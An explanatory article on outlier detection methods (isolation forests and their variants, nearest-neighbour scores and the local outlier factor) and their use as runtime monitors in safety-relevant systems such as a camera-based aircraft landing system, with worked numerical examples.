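# Outlier detection with isolation forests, density and nearest-neighbour scores in safety-relevant systems

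## What is an outlier detector asked to do in a safety-relevant system?

Outlier detection, or anomaly detection, is the task of finding data points that differ markedly from most of the data around them. Statisticians first used it to clean data sets before computing averages. Banks now use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories use it to find damaged parts. A detector usually gives each input an outlier score, which is higher for more unusual inputs. An engineer picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes it. Isolation forests, nearest-neighbour detectors and density detectors compute this score in different ways.

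In systems where a failure can hurt people, outlier detectors can also stop a machine-learning model from acting on an input unlike its training data.

### From the camera to the fallback

A landing system that uses a camera to find the runway is one example of where an outlier detector is used. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a system and tested it on synthetic landing images. The camera supplies an image, and other instruments supply the aircraft's position and attitude. A rule-based check compares the position and attitude with the designers' limits for the approach, such as a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and a distance of at most 3 nautical miles.

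If the aircraft is within those limits, an outlier detector reduces the image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each number over the training images and marked off its extreme tails, such as the outermost 1%. The detector rejects an image if any number falls in a tail. If the image passes, a neural network draws a box around the runway, and the landing system can work out the aircraft's position from the box. A last check on the network's internal values can still reject the result.

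Rejection helps only if the system has something else to do. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list human intervention and safe fallback mechanisms as responses to an alarm, and point out that designers have to build provisions for them into the architecture early. On a crewed aircraft, the fallback could be for the pilots to fly the approach themselves.

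A runtime monitor is a component that watches a deployed model and can reject its input or output while the system runs. An outlier detector is one kind. Other monitors check only the model's output. For example, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to reject faulty position estimates from a landing camera.

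Engineers would generally prefer a written rule to a statistical score, because they can verify a rule. They can write one for position and attitude but mostly not for the content of an image, and a rule about the values of individual neurons would mean nothing to a safety engineer. They usually cannot train a classifier to recognise the dangerous images either, because labelled anomalies often do not exist (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*), and any that do rarely cover all the ways things can go wrong. That leaves an unsupervised detector, which models only the normal data and needs no examples of anomalies.

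### Outlier, novelty, out-of-distribution

An outlier, or anomaly, is a data point that differs markedly from most of the data it is compared with. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace this wording to a 1969 definition of samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They complain that the definition specifies neither a measure of deviation nor what counts as "markedly". Every detector therefore needs a score to measure deviation and a threshold to set the cut-off.

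Classical statistical methods compare a point with the other points in the same sample. Machine learning methods usually compare new inputs with a training set collected earlier. A novelty is an input of a kind that the training data did not contain. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the one that produced the training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution.

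An outlier can be in-distribution. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of cats, where a dog comes from a different distribution but a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an improbable member of the right one. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding both are essentially the same. That is fair for the computation, but the right response to an alarm can depend on the kind of outlier, which can't be determined from the score alone. A landing system should cope with a rare but legitimate runway, whereas a replacement camera with a different lens may call for new training data.

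The literature does not use its terms consistently, so a reader has to check what each paper means by them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most work on OOD detection takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so that only an object of a new class counts as OOD. Salehi and colleagues find that researchers use the terms interchangeably even where the formal problems differ.

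### Clean and contaminated training data

A difference with more practical weight concerns the training data. In one setting the data may already contain anomalies that nobody has noticed. Ruff and colleagues write this as a mixture,

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻,

where P is the distribution that produced the data, P⁺ is normal behaviour, P⁻ is the anomalies, and η, the contamination rate, is the share of anomalies. In the other setting engineers take the data to be clean, so that η is zero. The documentation of a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, reserves "outlier detection" for contaminated data and "novelty detection" for clean data.

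Suppose a vibration sensor on a pump records for a year, and a bearing is already failing for 3% of that time. The faulty readings resemble one another and form a dense cluster. A detector fitted to the whole year may treat that cluster as normal operation, because the readings aren't labelled as faulty. If the engineers had removed the faulty readings before fitting, later readings of the same kind would fall in an empty region and score high. For this reason, according to the scikit-learn documentation, anomalies must not form a dense cluster when the training data is contaminated, but they may when it is clean.

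In practice, engineers can rarely be sure that a training set is clean, according to Ruff and colleagues. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 runway images used for training in a public landing data set against their own specified approach and found that only 7,868, about 64%, complied. They could remove the rest because they had a rule to check against. Without such a rule, engineers can draw the boundary of normality more tightly, so that it excludes some of the training data, and accept more false alarms.

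### How inputs come to differ

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the correct answer for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Fog, for example, changes how a runway looks but not where it is. Hodge and colleagues name other causes, including blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. In semantic shift, new kinds of things appear, such as a type of vehicle on the runway that was not in any training image.

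Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should raise an alarm. Yang and colleagues note that designers normally expect a model to cope with changes in appearance, so most OOD research focuses only on detecting new classes. They make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a model should make predictions only for inputs like its training data. Dario and colleagues count both kinds of shift as threats to the landing system. Their approach is more cautious, but the detector will also reject foggy images in which the network would have found the runway.

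Hodge and colleagues include concept shift under semantic shift. Concept shift is difficult for every detector described so far because the inputs keep their distribution while the right answer changes. For example, if a plant replaces a pipe with a weaker one, a pressure that used to be safe becomes dangerous, but the pressure readings look the same as before. A detector that receives only those readings cannot detect the change.

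Sensor data also differ in how much of the record one needs in order to notice the anomaly.

- A point anomaly is a single odd value. A temperature channel that normally runs between 20 and 90 °C reports 400 °C.
- A contextual anomaly is odd only under the circumstances. A reading of 85 °C is ordinary for an engine under load and alarming for one that has been off for six hours.
- A collective anomaly is a group of values that are odd together. A pressure signal that always oscillates sits at exactly its average for a minute, and each value taken singly is unremarkable.

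A detector that scores one reading at a time can detect only the 400 °C reading. To detect the warm idle engine, it also needs the engine's state as a feature (a number describing the input), and to detect the flat pressure signal, it needs readings over a window of time. The choice of inputs therefore determines much of what a detector can find, whichever algorithm is used.

### Three sets that do not coincide

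The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system should work as intended. The idea comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. For the runway camera, Dario and colleagues require a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft within the approach limits of exactly one runway, an unobstructed view, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Such a list is hard to write. EASA separates the domain of the whole system from that of the AI component, but developers have no further guidance on defining either. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore proposes a method for defining both.

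Picture the ODD as a large circle. Inside it lies a smaller circle, the distribution of the training data. A third circle, also inside the ODD, holds the inputs on which the model answers correctly, and it overlaps the training circle without matching it. Three kinds of trouble fall in different places:

- **Outside the design domain.** The aircraft approaches in fog. The system was never meant to work there, whatever the network makes of the image.
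- **Inside the design domain, outside the training data.** The day is clear and the approach correct, but the ground is covered in snow and no training image showed snow. The network may find the runway anyway.
- **Inside both, and the model errs.** The image resembles thousands from training, and the network still puts the box in the wrong place.

Hodge and colleagues give a parallel set of cases for a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign belongs to the domain but appears in only a few training images. The model did not learn another sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues call this last case out-of-distribution with respect to the model, while Dario and colleagues would call it an in-distribution error. The second name is more useful for judging outlier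 detectors because it separates a fault of the model from a property of the input.

The nesting of the circles is an idealisation, as the 36% of non-compliant landing images shows. An outlier detector that compares inputs with training data measures only one of the three boundaries. Dario and colleagues treat that boundary as a rough proxy for the model's errors, but on their ordinary test images the four-number check caught only about a fifth of the images the network got wrong.

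### Counting misses and false alarms

Take an invented test of 10,000 landing images, of which 100 are anomalous.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is the share of anomalies that trigger no alarm, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that trigger one, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. It is low mainly because anomalies are rare in the test.

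All of these figures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal point, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and chance gives 0.5. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

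FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. If catching 95 of the 100 anomalous images means raising alarms on 2,970 normal ones, FPR95 is 30%. Papers define this metric differently, which can mislead. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. By that definition, the same detector has an FPR95 of 20%, as the table shows.

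The rows are also ambiguous, because "anomalous" can mean either that an image came from outside the training distribution or that the network got it wrong. The same alarms will produce different miss rates under the two definitions. Dario and colleagues use the network's errors. Their "safety gain" is the share of all images on which the network errs and the monitor rejects, "residual hazard" is the share on which the network errs and the monitor accepts, and "availability cost" is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects. These measures are more closely related to harm, although a misplaced box does not necessarily lead to an accident.

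### The assumption underneath

All of these detectors rely on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, which is that most normal data occupy a small region of the space of possible inputs and anomalies are not concentrated there. Some well-known methods also implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely anywhere in that space. Using these detectors for safety therefore assumes that whatever matters will be rare and will differ from normal data in the features the detector receives.

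Anomalies are not always rare, and they do not always look different from normal data. Readings from the failing bearing were not rare enough in the year of pump data. Ruff and colleagues warn that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from each other as much as they differ from patients, or more. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a record of an aircraft at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet, which lies outside the design domain of its example. A scaling error changes the altitude to 2,000 feet, which places the record among ordinary take-off data. The model then returns a flight-control value suited to the wrong altitude, and no outlier score computed from speed and altitude would flag the input.

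## How does an isolation forest score an input, and what does it overlook?

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008 and described it more fully in 2012. An isolation forest cuts the data at random places until every point is alone, and counts the cuts needed to isolate each point. Anomalies are few and different from the rest, so they usually end up alone after only a few cuts. Most outlier detectors instead describe what normal data look like and measure how far an input departs from that description.

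### Building the trees and computing the score

A forest is a collection of trees. The algorithm builds each one as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training data, usually 256 points.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Pick a cut value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the current group of points.
4. Send the points below the cut to one side and the others to the other side.
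5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each side, until a group contains a single point or only identical points, or until the tree reaches a depth limit.

The usual number of trees is 100, each with its own subsample. To score an input, the detector passes it down every tree, turning left or right at each cut, and counts the cuts until the input reaches an end. That count is the path length, h. The average over all trees, E[h], gives the outlier score:

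s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n.

Here n is the size of the subsample and H(m) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Dividing by c(n) puts path lengths from subsamples of different sizes on a common scale. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a standard data structure with the same form as an isolation tree. For 256 points, c(n) is about 10.2. An average path of 4 cuts gives a score of 0.76, 10.2 cuts gives 0.5, and 13 cuts gives 0.42.

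The depth limit is the depth of a perfectly balanced tree, which for 256 points is 8, because 2⁸ = 256. Cortes (2024) explains in *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection*, the manual for the isotree software package, that trees are limited to the usual depth because a point only counts as an outlier if its path is shorter than usual, so deeper cuts add little. If an input reaches the limit in a group of several training points, the algorithm estimates how many more cuts it would have needed and adds that to the path length. For a group of 20, the estimate is c(20), or about 5.2, so the path length is 8 + 5.2 = 13.2.

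These settings limit the memory and computation the method needs. A tree built on 256 points has at most 511 nodes, so 100 trees have at most 51,100. Scoring an input takes at most 8 comparisons per tree, or 800 in all, however large the original training set was. Knowing this maximum in advance helps engineers who design runtime monitors.

Default settings differ between programs. MATLAB's iforest function and the scikit-learn library both default to 100 trees and 256 points per tree, while the isotree package defaults to 500 trees and up to 10,000 points per tree. Two isolation forests may therefore rank the same inputs differently.

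### The expected depth of a point on a line

It is hard to tell from the algorithm alone which points a forest will find. But with a single feature, one can calculate the exact average path length over infinitely many trees. Pelletier (2024) derived an analytical expression for the score in this limit in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a formula short enough to work by hand in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*. They assume fully grown trees, with no subsampling or depth limit.

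Sort the training points so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and consider one of them, xᵢ. Somewhere to its left is a gap between two neighbouring points, xⱼ₋₁ and xⱼ. A cut in that gap lengthens the path of xᵢ by one, but only if it comes before any cut in the gaps nearer to xᵢ. Once a nearer gap has been cut, the more distant one belongs to a different group. Cuts fall uniformly at random, so the chance that the first cut between xⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ falls in this particular gap is the gap's share of that distance, (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁). Cuts elsewhere do not affect this chance. Adding up the chances for all gaps on both sides gives the expected depth:

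h(xᵢ) = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) for j = 2 to i, plus Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ) for j = i+1 to n.

*RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) interprets each term as the apparent size of a gap seen from the point, which is the gap's length divided by the distance from the point to the gap's far end. The gap next to the point always contributes 1. A gap of the same length further away looks smaller and contributes less.

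The seven readings 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10 form two groups of three with a lone 5 between them. For 5, the gaps on the left contribute 3/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 1.45 to the expected depth, and the gaps on the right contribute the same, giving 2.90. For 0, all six gaps lie to the right, and the expected depth is 1/1 + 1/2 + 3/5 + 3/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 = 2.69.

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
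| Expected depth | 2.69 | 3.41 | 3.27 | 2.90 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 2.69 |

A smaller depth means a higher outlier score. The forest therefore ranks 0 and 10, which are ordinary members of their groups, as more anomalous than 5, although 5 is three times as far from its nearest neighbour. (A nearest-neighbour score puts 5 first.)

In the readings 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, the gap next to the outlier is again 3, but the outlier is at one end of the range.

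| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected depth | 2.66 | 3.51 | 3.83 | 3.93 | 3.83 | 3.28 | 1.88 |

This time the outlier ranks first by a wide margin. One cut can isolate a point at the end, but a point in the middle needs a cut on each side, so its depth is at least 2.

A real fault can produce a lone reading between two large groups of normal ones. For example, a valve that is normally either open or shut may stick halfway, and its position sensor will then report a value in between. An isolation forest given only this sensor's readings may score that value as less anomalous than some normal ones.

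### How wide the gap has to be

Zheng and colleagues worked out how far anomalies must be from normal points for the forest to rank them first, and did the same for a kNN score that averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours. They write U and L for the largest and smallest gaps between neighbouring normal points, κ for U/L, δ for U − L, and n₀ and n₁ for the numbers of normal points and anomalies.

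| Position of the anomalies | Gap needed by an isolation forest | Gap needed by a kNN score |
|---|---|---|
| One point at the edge | more than U × κ guarantees detection | grows with k × δ |
| One point between two equal groups | grows with √(n₀ × κ) | grows with k × δ |
| A cluster of n₁ points at the edge | grows with n₁² × κ | grows with k × δ |

The guarantee for a point at the edge is weak, because real data nearly always contain some very small gaps, which make κ large. The proofs assume that κ is at least √(n+3). Zheng and colleagues found that this held for 930,738 of 933,440 features in a public collection of data sets. With 256 points, κ is then at least 16, so the guarantee covers only outliers whose gap is more than 16 times the largest normal gap. A forest will often still rank outliers with smaller gaps first.

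Evenly spaced readings show more clearly how much position matters. With 256 of them, an outlier at the edge ranks first under the depth formula as soon as its gap exceeds the normal spacing. If the same readings form two groups of 128 with one point midway between, that point ranks first only when it is about 17 spacings from each group.

In the table, the kNN conditions depend on k, which the user has to choose, while the forest conditions depend only on the data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive to central anomalies but adapt better without tuning. The claim about tuning needs qualifying because their trees use all the data, whereas a practical forest has a subsample size, and changing it can change which anomalies the forest finds.

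The theory also covers only data with one feature. With two features, the expected depth of a point is neither the sum of a left part and a right part nor the average of the depths on the two axes. Zheng and colleagues show this with the points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). The expected depth of (1, 1) is 491/288, but averaging over the axes gives 492/288. For (3, 4) it is 745/288, but adding the two parts gives 744/288. The errors are tiny, but these four points lie almost on a straight line, and the example is enough to rule out a simple extension of the formula. Zheng and colleagues suspect that no general formula exists.

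### Masking and swamping

Masking happens when anomalies are so numerous and close together that they hide one another. The forest quickly cuts the cluster off from the normal data but needs many more cuts to separate its members, so their paths become long. Swamping happens when normal points lie so close to the anomalies that the forest needs many cuts to separate the two. Normal points may then score as high as the anomalies. Both problems get worse as the number of points in a tree grows.

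The pump with the failing bearing shows how subsampling helps. At one vibration reading a minute, a year has 525,600 readings, of which 3%, or 15,768, are faulty. Suppose the normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the faulty ones between 2.00 and 2.01. If every tree used the whole year, a reading in the middle of the faulty cluster would, by the depth formula, have a depth of about 20.8 and a score of 0.57. The lowest normal reading would have a depth of 14.2 and a score of 0.68, so it would look more anomalous than the fault.

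A subsample of 256 readings contains only about eight faulty ones. A reading in the middle of these has a depth of about 5.6 and a score of 0.68, compared with 6.6 and 0.64 for the lowest normal reading, so the fault now ranks first. With a threshold of 0.6, the subsampled forest would catch the middle of the faulty cluster, which the forest built on the whole year would miss. The subsampled forest would also raise false alarms on some readings near the ends of the normal range.

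Researchers have reached conclusions that seem to conflict about whether isolation forests detect clustered anomalies. Ting (2010) argues in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest* that an isolation forest ranks points by "mass", the number of points in a region regardless of how tightly they are packed. In one example, a tight cluster of 20 anomalies lies beside 1,000 widely spread normal points. Distance and density scores based on nearest neighbours rank the cluster as the most normal part of the data, while a mass score ranks it as anomalous. But Pelletier proved that isolation forests fail to detect dense clusters of anomalies as the sample grows without limit, although they tolerate sparsely scattered anomalies in the training data.

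The two results are compatible if the subsample stays small. A subsample of 256 from Ting's example would contain about five anomalies, which is far from the limit that Pelletier studied. An engineer who raises the subsample size, hoping to improve accuracy, moves closer to that limit.

Small subsamples can also leave out rare but legitimate conditions. If a machine spends 0.1% of its time in a particular safe mode, about 77% of subsamples of 256 readings will contain none from that mode. In trees built from those subsamples, the mode looks new, and its readings may trigger false alarms.

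### Beyond the range of the training data

For the temperature channel that normally runs between 20 and 90 °C, an isolation forest gives readings of 91 °C and 400 °C the same score, although one would expect 400 °C to score far higher.

This happens because every cut lies between the smallest and largest training values in its group. Readings of 91 °C and 400 °C both fall on the upper side of every temperature cut, so they follow the same path as the highest reading in the tree's subsample. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with one feature, any input beyond the last training point has the same expected depth as that point. The argument also applies to one feature among many, as long as each cut uses a single feature and the other values stay the same.

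Clean training data make this worse. When the second set of readings included the outlier 8, its expected depth was 1.88 and it stood out clearly. Suppose engineers remove it and train on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. New readings of 8 and 8,000 then both have an expected depth of 2.28, the same as the ordinary training value 5, so no threshold can flag either of them without also flagging 5.

An isolation forest may give a grossly faulty sensor the same score as a slightly unusual one. Engineers can easily guard against this with a separate range check on each channel, like the rule-based check on the aircraft's position in the landing system.

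### Bands and ghost clusters

A standard isolation forest cuts on one feature at a time, so in a plot of two features all its cuts are horizontal or vertical. In *Extended Isolation Forest*, Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) mapped the scores for points drawn from a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on the origin. The score should rise equally in all directions, but the map showed a cross of lower scores along both axes. Points near (4, 0) and (3, 3) are about equally far from the centre, but the first lies in the path of many more of the cuts that divide up the centre of the cloud. The forest therefore needs more cuts to isolate it and gives it a lower score.

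The problem was worse with two clouds, centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0). Their bands of low scores crossed near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data, and looked like two further clusters there. Hariri and colleagues call these "ghost" clusters and warn that the forest would most likely classify an anomaly near the origin as normal. When the points were scattered around a wave-shaped curve, the forest treated the whole wave as one rectangular block, so an anomaly between two crests was also scored as normal.

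Ghost clusters can hide contextual anomalies such as the warm idle engine. When the detector receives both the engine's load and its temperature, normal records form two clusters, one idle and cool, the other loaded and hot. The warm idle engine falls on the corner between them, where a ghost cluster appears.

In a single tree, if the first cut is on load, the warm idle engine ends up with the idle, cool records. Its temperature is extreme among them, but later temperature cuts fall only within the range of those records, so the tree scores it like the warmest of the cool engines. If the first cut is on temperature, the engine ends up with the hot records, and the tree scores it like the most lightly loaded of those. Either way, its score is about as high as that of a point on the edge of a normal cluster. Adding load as a feature may therefore not be enough when the cuts are axis-parallel.

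### Cutting at an angle

Hariri and colleagues tried two remedies. The first rotates the subsample by a random angle before building each tree. Each tree still has its bands, but they point in different directions and largely cancel out in the average. They prefer the second remedy, the extended isolation forest, which replaces each single-feature cut with a plane at a random angle. The algorithm draws a random direction v and a random point p within the range of the current group, and sends an input x to one side if (x − p)·v ≤ 0. The bands and ghost clusters disappear from the maps, and they found no appreciable difference in computing time. A single slanted cut could separate the warm idle engine from both normal clusters.

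Slanted cuts can reduce the problem with inputs beyond the training range, but they do not remove it. A forest has a finite number of cuts, so the score stays constant along any straight line away from the data once the line has crossed its last cut. However, the line may cross slanted cuts well outside the training range, so the score can keep changing farther out than in a standard forest.

When cuts are made at random angles, every feature has the same influence. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) lets the user favour some features by making certain angles more likely. Cuts perpendicular to a feature's axis isolate unusual values of that feature faster than cuts parallel to it. An engineer could use this to make a detector more sensitive to oil pressure than to cabin temperature, for example, but would need to know beforehand which features matter for safety.

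Deep isolation forest, as Cao and colleagues describe it, passes the data through several neural networks with random, untrained weights and builds ordinary isolation trees on the outputs. A straight cut through a network's output corresponds to a curved boundary in the original data, which can follow shapes that no single straight cut can.

### Choosing the cuts instead of drawing them

Other variants choose their cuts less randomly. SCiForest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou published in 2010, is designed to detect clustered anomalies. Like the extended forest, it combines a few features into a slanted cut, but it tries several random combinations and keeps the best. Cortes gives two features and ten attempts as the recommended settings. The algorithm also places the cut where the values on the two sides are least spread out on average. A small dense cluster is then likely to be separated whole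 near the top of the tree.

Cortes notes that the criterion SCiForest uses to guide its cuts works well for extreme values in single features. Another criterion, which weights the two sides of a cut by their size, finds outliers better when the normal data form several groups, but it does worse on inputs outside the range of the training data. A developer who tests only on data within that range would not notice this weakness.

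PIDForest changes both the cuts and the score used in an isolation forest. It uses optimisation to choose which feature to cut, to find cuts that separate sparse regions from crowded ones. It then scores a region by its sparsity, which is the region's share of the total volume divided by its share of the data. *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2022) gives the example of blood pressure readings above 300, which make up a quarter of the measured range but occur in only 0.1% of patients. The sparsity of that region is 0.25/0.001, or 250, compared with an average of 1 over all the data.

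Choosing which feature to split on helps most when many features are irrelevant. In an experiment reported in *PIDForest* (2019), researchers added 50 noise features to two medical data sets of six features each. On the mammography data, performance fell by 15% for a standard isolation forest and by 2% for PIDForest. On the thyroid data, it fell by 20% and 13% respectively. The sparsity score also contributed to PIDForest's performance. When the researchers scored by depth instead, its AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.783 on the mammography data and from 0.876 to 0.847 on the thyroid data.

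### Replacing cuts with distances

Some methods isolate points without using cuts. Cao and colleagues describe one, iNNE, that draws a sphere around each point of a subsample, just large enough to reach the nearest other point. An input inside a sphere gets a score that compares the sphere's size with that of the neighbouring sphere. An input outside all the spheres gets the maximum score of 1, so the 400 °C reading would no longer score the same as a reading at the top of the normal range.

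RIFT, by Szalai and Horváth, is based on the depth formula. It connects all training points by a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that joins them all. For a given point, it divides the length of each link by the distance from the point to the link's farther end and adds the results. On a single feature, the links are the gaps between neighbouring readings, and the sum is exactly the expected depth in an isolation forest of infinitely many full trees. RIFT therefore also ranks 0 ahead of 5 in the first set of seven readings. With several features, it uses ordinary distances, which do not depend on how the axes are oriented, so the bands do not arise.

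The basic version involves no randomness, which helps when engineers have to reproduce an alarm. But it needs the distance between every pair of points, which becomes impractical for large data sets. Szalai and Horváth therefore offer a version that averages over many small trees, each built on a random subset of points and features. On benchmark data, they report about the same accuracy as a standard isolation forest, with less variation between runs.

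RIFT also treats inputs beyond the training range differently from a standard isolation forest. The version with many small trees attaches a new input to the nearest training point by an extra link. That link always contributes 1, and the other links contribute less the farther the input is from the training data. Trained on the readings 0 to 5, this version would give a reading of 8 a depth of 1.88 and a reading of 80 a depth of 1.06, whereas a standard isolation forest gives both a depth of 2.28.

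## How do nearest-neighbour and density methods score an input?

Nearest-neighbour methods score an input by its distance from the closest training points, whereas isolation forests don't measure distance. Density methods estimate how crowded the training data are around the input and give a high score where those data are sparse. The two families are closely related, because points in a crowded region have near neighbours.

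### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The k-th-neighbour score is the distance r_k from the input to its k-th nearest training point. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim proposed ranking points this way in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000). The average-distance score is the mean distance from the input to its k nearest training points, an idea that *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) credits to Angiulli and Pizzuti (2002). When the input is itself a training point, it does not count as its own neighbour.

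For the seven readings from the isolation forest example, the k-th-neighbour scores are:

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| k = 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When k is 1 or 2, scoring by distance to the kth neighbour ranks the lone 5 first, which the isolation forest did not do. When k is 3, the 5 ranks below 0 and 10. Each outer group has only three members, so the third neighbour of 0 is the 5 itself, five units away. The average distance to the k nearest neighbours still ranks the 5 first at k = 3, with a score of 3.33 against 2.67 for 0. At k = 4, the 5 scores 3.5 and the 0 scores 4, so the 5 no longer ranks first.

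The distance also keeps growing as an input moves further outside the training range. If the highest training temperature is 90 °C, readings of 91 °C and 400 °C score 1 and 310 at k = 1, whereas an isolation forest gives both the same score.

### How large should k be?

Every group of normal points must have more than k members, or some of their k nearest neighbours will lie in another group and the points will look isolated. A cluster of anomalies must have no more than k members, or all k neighbours of each anomaly will lie inside the cluster and its score will be low. (Both limits are one lower for a new input outside the training set.) Suppose a plant's records contain 30 readings from a legitimate start-up mode and 200 from a recurring fault, both far from everything else. No value of k will both accept the start-up mode and flag the fault.

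A large k also makes single outliers harder to find. Zheng and colleagues prove that, on one feature, the average-distance score is certain to rank an outlier at the edge of the data first only if its distance to the nearest normal point exceeds U + (k − 1)δ/2. Here U is the largest gap between neighbouring normal points, and δ is the difference between the largest and smallest of these gaps. If the gaps range from 0.5 to 1.5, the outlier must be more than 1.5 away for this guarantee at k = 1, and more than 11 away at k = 20.

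Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, recommend a k between 10 and 50 as a rule of thumb. They point out that k can't be tuned on held-out labelled data, as it can for a classifier, because an unsupervised detector has no labels. A medical study, *Establishing a many-cytokine signature via multivariate anomaly detection*, uses a k of 20, which is large enough to smooth out random fluctuations and usually small enough to describe only a point's neighbourhood. It calls the best choice of k an open problem. Neither choice of k accounts for how often a hazard occurs in the training data.

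Some methods avoid fixing k in advance. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) describes trying several values of k for each input and keeping the one that gives the highest score. The local correlation integral (LOCI) tries all neighbourhood sizes. Goldstein and Uchida note that its running time grows with the cube of the number of points, compared with the square for ordinary nearest-neighbour methods.

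### LOF: comparing a point with its neighbours

A single distance threshold works badly when normal data are tightly packed in one place and loose in another. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) introduced in *LOF*, therefore compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It takes three steps:

1. The reachability distance of a point p from a neighbour o is the ordinary distance d(p, o), but never less than the neighbour's own k-th-neighbour distance: reach(p, o) = max{r_k(o), d(p, o)}. This evens out random differences between points that are all very close to o.
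2. The local reachability density, lrd(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance of p from its k neighbours.
3. LOF(p) is the average lrd of the k neighbours divided by lrd(p).

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means the point is in a region about as dense as its neighbours'. Larger values mean the point is more isolated than its neighbours.

For example, a machine might have a tightly controlled mode that gives the readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a loose mode that gives 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A reading of 9 lies just outside the tight mode. With k = 2, its neighbours are 4 and 3, at distances 5 and 6. Each distance exceeds that neighbour's own k-th-neighbour distance, so the average reachability distance is 5.5 and the density is 1/5.5, or 0.18. The neighbours each have a density of 0.67, so the LOF is 0.67/0.18, or about 3.7.

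| Reading | 4 | 9 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-neighbour distance | 2 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Local reachability density | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| LOF | 1.25 | 3.67 | 1.25 | 0.67 |

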